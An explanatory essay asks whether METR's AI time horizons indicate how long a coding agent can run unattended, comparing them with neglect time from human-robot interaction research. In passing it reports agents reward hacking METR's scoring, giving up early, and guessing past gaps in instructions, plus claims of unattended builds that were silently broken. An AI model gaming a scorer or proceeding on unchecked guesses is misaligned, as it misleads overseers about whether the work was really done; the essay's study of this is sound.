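# Whether AI time horizons show how long an agent can run unattended

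## The question and the three kinds of time involved

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need for them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Because the figures are given in minutes and hours, readers can easily mistake them for how long the system can work alone. Researchers who study how people supervise robots have a separate measure for that, called neglect time, which is how long a machine's performance stays acceptable after its supervisor stops paying attention to it. Whether a time horizon can stand in for neglect time now matters in practice, because people leave AI systems working overnight.

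*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer who reads this figure in the spring of 2026 might wonder whether they can give the model a big job, such as moving an application from one database to another, at eight in the evening, go to bed and collect the result at eight in the morning.

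METR revised its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. By the same reasoning, if those forty hours were clock time, the developer could leave at eight on Monday morning and come back at midnight on Tuesday.

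METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with a running list of measurements, begins its frequently asked questions with whether the time horizon is the length of time an agent can act autonomously. The answer is no. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) attributes misreadings of this kind to the chart's fame, arguing that a metric loses precision when it becomes a meme. But METR's answer doesn't tell developers how long an agent can run unattended, and the time horizon is the best-known number they have. It could be a rough guide, a safe lower limit, or no guide at all.

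### Agents, scaffolds, runs and interventions

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A coding agent might read a few files, change one of them, run the program's tests, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, one user instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

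The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result as text. It then asks for the next action and repeats this until the model stops or hits a limit. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds that programmers use in their work, and METR has used both in its tests along with simpler ones. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, partly to choose a suitable scaffold and to fix failures that have little to do with the model's ability. A time horizon therefore describes a model together with a scaffold, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model.

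A run is one attempt at one task. METR normally gives an agent six runs at each task and limits the time and the amount of text the model may process in each. No human helps during these runs, though somebody may when an agent is used at work. An intervention is any human act during a run that corrects, redirects, answers or stops the agent. The agent may prompt one by stopping to offer a choice between two approaches or to request a missing password, or the user may step in after seeing that the agent lacks some technical background or has hung. Someone who only reads along is not intervening, but is still attending to the agent.

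According to Anthropic's February 2026 description of Claude Code, its default settings required the user to approve each action by hand. With those settings, our developer's agent would stop moments after the developer went to bed, whatever its time horizon. To leave it running unattended, the developer would have to turn the approvals off.

### One task, three times

Suppose the developer also has a smaller job, which is to let customers log in to a web application through an outside account. A skilled programmer who had never seen the application would need four hours to do it. The agent works on it for 48 minutes. After 15 of those minutes, it reaches a question that the instructions don't cover and only the developer can answer, which is what should happen to customers who already have a password.

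The four hours are the human task time, which is how long a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete the task, whether or not an agent ever attempts it. Both skill and context affect this time. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein mentions a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table of data. An experienced data scientist might write it in a few minutes, a junior one in 15 to 30. Prior context also shortens the time. METR compares the people behind its figures to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and the programmer who wrote the web application might well add the login in much less than four hours.

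The 48 minutes are the running time, which is the clock time the agent spends working on the task. This includes waiting for a test to finish but not waiting for the developer to wake up. The number is invented, but it is realistic for the agent to be faster than a person, since METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR gives no exact times because they vary so much with the setup and the company that hosts the model.

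One overnight session shows how much the setup can matter. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) accounts for every second of a 14.6-hour session in which agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after the other. The model's own thinking and writing took 227 minutes, or 26% of the total. Tests that operate the app's screens took 292 minutes, and checks and video recordings on a simulated phone took another 287. An AI agent sorted the time into these categories, with an expected error of about 10% at the edges, which is too small to change the overall result. Before building the other ten features, the agents had reworked the screen tests, which cut the time for the full set from 875 seconds to 375. With the old tests, the same model would have taken longer to build the same features, and the time a person needs for the programming would not have predicted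 how much longer.

Unattended time is how long the agent runs without anyone watching or steering it. If the developer looks away at the start and comes back when the agent asks its question, that is 15 minutes. If the developer has gone to bed, what happens next depends on the agent. It may stop and wait, in which case it does only 15 minutes of work in the 12 hours the developer is away and still has 33 minutes left to do. Or it may guess the answer and finish in 48 minutes, all of them unattended. If the guess is right, the login is done, but if it is wrong, the last 33 minutes of work are based on a mistake. At this task's rate of five human minutes to one agent minute, that is as much as two and three quarter hours of a programmer's work to inspect and perhaps throw away.

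The developer could not have predicted the question at minute 15 from either the four-hour figure or the 48 minutes. The question arose because the instructions had a gap, and fuller instructions would have prevented it without changing the human task time.

Unattended time is also the hardest of the three to observe from outside. Companies that study agents in use record turns instead. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a sequence of the agent's interactions bounded by human input. A long turn shows that the user typed nothing during that time, but not whether they were watching the agent work.

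### Why the length of an absence matters

The developer must first decide how often to check on the agent. If a mistake is equally likely at any moment between two checks, it goes unseen for half the interval on average, which is six hours with a check every 12 hours and half an hour with hourly checks. Hourly checks reduce the amount of work a mistake spoils, but they interrupt the developer's sleep. To choose sensibly between them, the developer needs to know how soon the agent is likely to make a mistake and how easy the mistake will be to notice.

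A ten-hour run without an intervention can look like a success when in fact nobody knew that one was needed. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) examined claims that agents had built complex software over hours or days with no human help. In the cases where he was reasonably sure that nobody had stepped in, the agents had not done the work reliably. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, usually indicated a high chance that the code was broken without its owners knowing. These cases show that the problem can occur, but they don't establish how often, because they rest on the judgement of a declared sceptic about the cases he examined.

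Yuvanelis (2026), in *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?*, describes a night on which no agent worked. A scheduled job was supposed to start coding agents, send their finished work to a shared server and write a report. The agent program had moved to another folder the day before, so every launch failed immediately. The job tried 12 times, and the morning report described a quiet night but also listed 12 pieces of finished work that supposedly needed sending by hand. The fault lay in the software around the agents, since no model ever started. Little was lost, as the whole run took 726 seconds. But the developer with the database should worry about relying on such a report, because the same false line had appeared 12 times two nights earlier, after real coding runs, and Yuvanelis had not caught it.

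How long a person can safely leave an agent alone also limits how many agents they can supervise. An agent that needs an answer every 15 minutes takes up much of a working day, while one that needs checking only each morning leaves time for others. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes an arrangement close to the second. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that works across eight code repositories (project folders with their full history of changes). It fixes failed tests, updates components and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. Although the agents run unattended, Holloran reviews every change before merging it, so a bad change waits in a queue instead of becoming the base for the next one.

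When several agents are open at once, somebody also has to decide which one to look at. Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, uses a program that shows all of them side by side and finds it good for spotting the one that is stuck on a question. But the program doesn't help Hall judge whether that agent should still be working on the question, so Hall has to read what the agent has been doing, which takes up the attention the arrangement was meant to save.

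### The inference in five premises

The inference from "this model has a 12-hour time horizon" to "I can leave it alone for 12 hours" requires at least five premises.

1. Human task time can stand for running time. The 12 hours in the published figure are hours of a person's work. The developer needs them to be hours on the bedside clock.

2. A 50% success rate is enough. The 12-hour figure marks the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The developer must be content with those odds for a task of that length, or have some cheap way to tell a good result from a bad one in the morning.

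3. Performance holds until the agent reaches the horizon. The developer pictures steady work for 12 hours, with trouble only afterwards. A success rate for whole tasks does not contain that picture, because it counts how many runs failed and leaves out when they went wrong.

4. The test tasks resemble the user's work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success that a computer can check. The developer's database move may depend on choices that colleagues made years ago and never wrote down.

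5. The published figure is still current. It belongs to a particular model in a particular scaffold, and to the set of tasks that METR was using at the time. By the night in question the developer may have a newer model, and METR may have corrected the old number.

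## What a task-completion time horizon measures

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks and marks each run as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of passing falls as the human task time rises. The 50% time horizon, quoted as 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, is the human task time at which the agent has a 50% chance of passing on this curve.

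*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the procedure. Of the models tested, OpenAI's o3 had the longest time horizon, about 110 minutes. METR had added tasks by the time it tested Opus 4.6, but it followed the same steps. It corrected an error in the statistics soon afterwards.

### The tasks

The first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven hard problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 were single steps of a software developer's work, each lasting one to 30 seconds. METR wrote these short tasks because models before 2023 could do little else.

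In a three-second task, the agent picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a file of commands for the computer. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files alone. In an eight-hour task, it must write code for a graphics processor to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, without breaking its existing features.

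In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The 12-hour figure comes from this version, which predates the tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a job that takes someone 12 hours isn't necessarily a 12-hour task. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. If the developer's database move consists of 180 separate queries that each need four minutes of rewriting, it would take a programmer 12 hours, but METR would count it as a four-minute task repeated 180 times.

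The definition gets harder to apply as tasks get longer, because long tasks can be divided among people. Cotra points out that a team can split up a month-long project and may finish it sooner, whereas two people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by having some agents assign work to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

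### The people and their times

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. They have not worked on the project before.

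A task's length in hours depends heavily on whose working time is measured. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. So a job that takes a developer one hour because they know the application well might count as a task of 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. A developer who compares their own estimate with the published horizon will therefore expect too much of the agent.

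When several people complete a task, METR combines their times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs nine, the geometric mean is three hours, while the ordinary average is five. Rein told AXRP that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and it doesn't want one slow attempt to dominate the figure.

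The mean covers successful attempts only. In the first suite, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286, so nearly half of the attempts on these longer tasks were left out of the task times. Rein acknowledged that a failure by a competent person is evidence that a task is hard, and he mentioned survival analysis as a way to use that evidence. This method from medicine could treat a failed attempt as one that might have succeeded with more time, but Rein thought METR would need more attempts per task to apply it well.

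Daniel Filan, the host of *AXRP*, worried that counting only successful times can make two tasks look equally hard even when far fewer people can do one of them. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for the smaller number of people who know how. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, because models solve Olympiad mathematics that very few people can do yet fail at errands that are only slightly complicated. METR hopes that the time a suitably trained person needs more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires, though Rein called this speculative.

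*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human success rates to answer a different question, which is how long a task can get before a person becomes a more reliable choice than the AI model. It plots success rate against task length for both, and takes the horizon to be the length at which the two curves cross.

For some tasks, METR has no usable human time because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. These estimates are most common for long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Rein thought that his example of a hard task, finding two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, had only an estimate. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed rating of eight hours, regardless of how long the attempts took.

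### The agents and their scores

A program scores each of the agent's runs, and the first paper used eight runs per task. Many tasks are scored only as success or failure. For tasks with a range of possible scores, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score that the people were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score from human runs of seven to nine hours, so some of those runs fell below it.

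An agent can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting the way the task is scored instead of doing it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and rescore them where necessary. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget. The runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

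METR's scoring doesn't distinguish between ways of failing, but the difference matters to someone who leaves an agent running overnight. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. An agent that gives up after ten minutes wastes the night, and one that keeps repeating itself also runs up a bill.

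The calculation of a time horizon doesn't use the agent's running time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed METR's public data, describes the table used for the calculation. Each row identifies an AI model, a task and a run, and gives the result and the human task time. A pass would be recorded the same way whether the agent took four minutes or four hours.

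### From passes and failures to a number of hours

METR assumes that an agent's chance of passing a task depends on the human task time in this way:

success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human task time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, its input is zero and the probability is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent.

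β determines how quickly the odds of success, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, fall as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives odds of (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, but if β is 0.5, the length has to quadruple to halve them.

The same rearrangement gives the horizon for any success rate p. Since the odds of success are p/(1 − p), the odds of failure are 1/p − 1, and the formula makes these equal to (t/h)^β. Solving for t gives

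t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5, the term in brackets equals 1, so t equals h. At p = 0.8, it equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is small, the 80% horizon is far below the 50% horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on METR's figures for it at release, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is 5.48 times the 80% horizon, so β = log 4 / log 5.48, or about 0.815. With h = 137 minutes, the formula gives these predictions for three of the task lengths described earlier:

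| Task | Human task time t | Odds of failure, (t/h)^β | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the molecular simulation's input files | 9 minutes | 0.11 | 90% |
| Write the data converter | 56 minutes | 0.48 | 67% |
| Speed up the trading program | 8 hours | 2.78 | 26% |

An agent's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. GPT-5 has about a one in four chance of completing a typical task three and a half times as long as its horizon, and it fails one in ten tasks that are a fifteenth as long as its horizon.

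These percentages describe tasks of a given length as a group, and can be badly wrong for any one task. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If repeated runs at a task were independent and succeeded at the rate the standard curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running an agent again after a failure is therefore less likely to help than a 50% success rate suggests, because the task may be one that the agent nearly always fails.

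METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one type of problem doesn't have too much influence on the estimates. Each task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of the weight of a task on its own.

Only two numbers define the fitted curve, so it can't bend at one end without moving at the other. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that, as a result, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In a March 2026 note, METR reported altering the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

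This happens because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a task that should be trivial for it. The formula gives such a failure a probability near zero, so fitting it requires a flatter curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve there. Mistakes on very short tasks therefore account for part of the 12-hour figure.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also accidentally flattened the curves by penalizing steep slopes. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, other reasonable curve shapes gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

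### Human task time as a guide to difficulty

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. This was mostly true in the first suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human task time accounted for about four fifths of the variation across tasks in the models' average success rate. The models also tended to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. It is therefore reasonable to place tasks on a single scale of difficulty, although human time measures that difficulty imperfectly.

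Item response theory, a standard statistical method from educational testing, estimates how hard each exam question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers alone. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies it to METR's data, treating tasks as the questions and AI models as the students. In this analysis, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of how long it takes a human, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

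Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They instead used a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models, whose steepness could vary but which could never fall. The curve came out close to straight over most of the range, but it was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes them three.

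Nguyen and Fithian find that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two increases look the same size on METR's chart because both are tenfold. An AI model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed on tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon. Their curve also predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it better than the standard approach did, on all 12 of the measures they used. Most of the improvement came from predictions for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

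The horizons discussed in 2026 are well above the flat stretch, so the finding has little direct effect on the 12-hour figure. But it removes the guarantee that hours mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the straight line. If METR manages to build such tasks, there could be another flat or steep stretch. A jump from 12 hours to 40 might then take only a small improvement in the AI model if the stretch is flat, or a very large one if it is steep.

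How long a task takes humans also predicts its difficulty for agents less well outside the kinds of tasks METR usually tests. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones that take humans the same time.

### How exact the hours are

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR randomly resamples the data thousands of times, first by task family, then by task within each family, then by run, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. In its March note, METR puts the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction. The uncertainty is much larger for Opus 4.6, whose horizon is near the top of the suite's range, and the upper limit of 66 hours is more than five times the estimate. METR's results page describes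 all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by 5 to 10%. METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the current suite. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the high scores METR recorded on them seem legitimate. The most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at the type of problem in RE-Bench, and that the suite has so few long tasks that this adds several hours to its horizon.

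The published intervals don't account for error in the human task times. In the March note, METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily take 3 hours or 48.

Errors of this size can inflate time horizons, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those whose length somebody overestimated. METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours shortened the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. METR also added noise to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR puts little weight on the exact results and says the true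 correction for the best models could be anything from nothing to a 60% cut.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) makes a correction in the opposite direction. Putting the failed human attempts back into the calculation raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is small relative to their existing width, but this assumes the errors are independent. If the human times are all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3.

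Comparisons between agents are much more reliable than the horizons' lengths in hours. All the agents face the same tasks with the same ratings, so if the suite's long tasks are easier than their ratings suggest, every agent's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues gave this as their reason for trusting the trend over time more than any single model's horizon. Consistent with this, ErnestScribbler's variations changed the estimated pace of progress by less than 10%. This would not hold if METR had given its harder tasks to its stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check because METR has not released the necessary data. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They ranked the AI models by ability alone, without converting it into human time, and after a simple change of scale the result almost exactly matched METR's chart.

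The developer with the database needs the odds of success on one job more than a ranking, and those odds are less sensitive to estimation error than the horizon itself. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of only about 0.6, which means its predicted chance of success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 12 hours, the predicted chance of passing a typical 12-hour task from the suite would fall from 50% to 38%. If it were 2.3 times longer, the chance would rise to 62%.

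## What neglect time measures

Even a developer who knew the agent's exact chance of success wouldn't know when to check on it. Roboticists worked on this question in the early 2000s, when Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen, Jacob Crandall and others at Brigham Young University wanted one person to direct several robots at once, for example to search a building for survivors. A person attending to one robot has to leave the others alone, so the researchers needed to know how long each robot could go without attention. They called this its neglect time.

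In their 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich described robots that need no human at all as an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They wanted robots that let a person accomplish more with the same amount of attention. Their measures therefore concern a person and a machine together, which later made neglect time hard to determine precisely.

### The neglect curve

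A neglect curve plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since somebody last attended to it. Olsen and Goodrich explain it with an imaginary robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives the robot a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its target. On any one stretch, the curve is flat and then drops straight to zero. But the distance to the next obstacle varies, so the average over many stretches slopes down gradually.

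A gentle slope in the curve can therefore hide sudden failures. The average falls to half its peak after ten minutes whether every robot has slowed to half speed by then or half of them have stopped while the others drive on as before.

The curve's shape depends mostly on how much the robot can do between instructions. A teleoperated robot, which a person steers directly, fails almost as soon as the person looks away. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) put the limit at about half a second, because the students in the experiment had to let go of the joystick to use the mouse. A fully autonomous robot's curve is flat because it performs equally well with or without attention, though the researchers expected its performance to be below the best a human driver could achieve. Robots that carry out an instruction and then need another fall between these extremes.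 Claude Code with its default approvals would be near the teleoperated end.

The curve doesn't always fall. Sycara (2016) reported that a swarm of robots may perform better if its operator delays the next command, an effect called neglect benevolence.

Harder tasks make the curve fall sooner, but a larger task isn't necessarily harder in this sense. Olsen and Goodrich point out that their robot would have the same neglect curve in a much larger field with thousands of trees and rocks, provided that the obstacles were no closer together. Similarly, the developer's database move might take a programmer 12 hours or 40, but the agent's time without help would depend on how often it reaches something it can't handle.

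Neglect time is how long the curve stays above the lowest acceptable level of performance, which someone has to choose. A lower level gives the same robot a longer neglect time, so the number means little unless the level is known.

Interaction time is how long the supervisor must then attend to the robot to bring its performance back up. The supervisor spends part of this time working out what has happened, and performance may keep falling during that time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, therefore have the supervisor turn back to the robot shortly before performance reaches the limit. They define neglect tolerance as neglect time and interaction time taken together. Other researchers use the term differently. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of the field, lists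 meanings that include how long a machine is idle and how long it operates without intervention.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a measure of a robot's current performance can be very wrong, because the robot may be getting closer to its target while driving into a dead end. Similarly, the agent that guessed wrongly about existing passwords wrote code as fast after the guess as before, so a curve of its working speed would have shown no decline.

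### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich combine the two times into three measures. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, they are:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

free time = 1 − attention demand

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = NT/IT + 1

Attention demand is the share of the supervisor's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out is the number of robots one person can run at once. Suppose a robot works acceptably for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Its attention demand is 2/20, or 10%. In the 18 minutes of neglect, the supervisor can attend to nine other robots for 2 minutes each, so the fan-out is 10.

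A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for long periods if the user describes its world and its goal in formal logic. Writing that description takes so much effort that the gain disappears. If better instructions extended the neglect time in the example from 18 minutes to an hour but took 10 minutes to write, the fan-out would drop from 10 to 7.

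Slowing a robot down also extends its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the robot in the example could go 36 minutes without attention, and the fan-out would rise to 19. But 19 robots at half speed do slightly less work than 10 at full speed. So an agent that spends most of the night waiting for slow tests may have a long neglect time without being any more capable.

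The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the supervisor is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would cap the example at seven robots.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor arrives the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising simulated military aircraft and added the time that an aircraft waits, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Their formula is

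fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

where WT is the waiting time. If each robot in the example waited 4 minutes for its 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out would drop from 10 to 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waits cut the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, and the main cause was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed them. Even when the aircraft were highly automated and the operator only had to deal with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. The developer who goes to bed just before the agent asks a question is an extreme case, with a waiting time of nearly 12 hours.

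False alarms also use up attention. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Elara, Calderon and colleagues (2010) used the extended neglect tolerance model, which counts the extra demands false alarms put on people, in experiments with humanoid soccer robots. Counting these demands significantly lowered the predicted fan-out in every experiment. *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (2010) adds that task difficulty affects both how often false alarms occur and how the robot performs. A coding agent that wakes its user to confirm a choice it had already made correctly would add the same kind of demand.

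Other refinements raise the estimated number of robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* allowed neglect and interaction times to vary and compared rules for choosing which robot gets attention next. The largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. This result comes from mathematics and simulation, and experiments with people have been less encouraging.

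### How Crandall and colleagues measured the curve

To measure a neglect curve, researchers have to make people neglect a robot for a known length of time. Crandall and colleagues had forty students who had never driven the robots guide a simulated one through mazes towards a goal. The students drove it for as long as they wanted, then clicked a button to leave it. The software then locked them out of that robot for a randomly chosen time, while they steered a second robot or, if it was also locked, added and subtracted two-digit numbers.

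The students did 120 ten-minute sessions using three kinds of control. In 15 sessions they steered with a joystick, in 48 they told the robot what to do at the next junction, and in 57 they placed a series of markers on a map for the robot to follow. The lockouts lasted 10 seconds for the joystick, 5 to 30 seconds for the junction commands and 10 to 60 seconds for the markers. Performance was the speed at which the robot approached its goal, divided by the speed it would have reached on the best route with no clutter.

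In mazes of moderate difficulty, robots following markers were still at about 40% of full capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while the others had reached or were approaching zero. If 40% were acceptable, the neglect time with markers would be about 30 seconds. But joystick control restored performance fastest. Crandall and Goodrich report in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that the other two methods took about ten seconds longer to reach their peak.

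The advantage of the markers shrank outside the simulator. Crandall and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight experienced users played Tetris whenever they had to leave the robot alone. The robot's performance still held up better under neglect with markers, but it reached higher peaks with junction commands. The real robot sometimes misplaced the markers because its estimate of its own position was imprecise. This problem didn't arise in simulation, where the markers had looked better almost everywhere.

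The researchers also tested whether curves measured on single robots could predict how a team performs. They measured the curves with 13 people, used them to calculate how long a three-robot team should take to reach a set of goals, and had 24 other people run such teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, teams that relied heavily on junction commands finished much sooner than predicted, because people parked robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear nearby. The calculation treated the robots as independent and did not account for this cooperation, but it still ranked the teams in almost exactly the right order.

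### A 50% threshold in robotics and at METR

Crandall and Goodrich set the lowest acceptable performance at 50% of the robot's peak. *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams* (Elara, Calderon and Zhou, 2011) raised it to 80% for a service robot that helps people walk. METR also publishes time horizons at 50% and 80%, but its percentages are success rates on tasks, not fractions of peak performance.

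In the robot studies, 50% is a level of performance, whereas in METR's work it is a chance of success. A robot at 50% approaches its goal half as fast as it does at its best, but it may still reach every goal. A neglect time at a 50% threshold and a 50% time horizon would therefore be different quantities even if both were 12 hours.

Neglect time and METR's time horizon are most alike for a machine that either works at full speed or has stopped. Average performance across many such machines falls to half its peak when half of them have stopped, so a threshold of half the peak corresponds to a 50% probability. But that is the probability that a machine is still running after a given time without attention, whereas METR's probability depends on the length of the task.

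Crandall and colleagues mention that the limit could instead be the longest time one can leave a robot and still be 90% confident that it won't fail, but they left this for future work. This limit would suit the developer better than an average, because finding the database half moved in the morning may be worse than finding it untouched.

### Activity time

Olsen and Wood's first method treated neglect time as a property of the machine. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. *Fan-out* (2004) reports that this method consistently gave longer times than people allowed the robots in practice.

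Videotapes of people using the robots showed why. Users could often see a dead end coming and redirected the robot before it got there. They also didn't trust it to get around small obstacles, so they set it shorter goals than it could have managed. Sometimes they watched a robot that was working well, so it was active but not being neglected.

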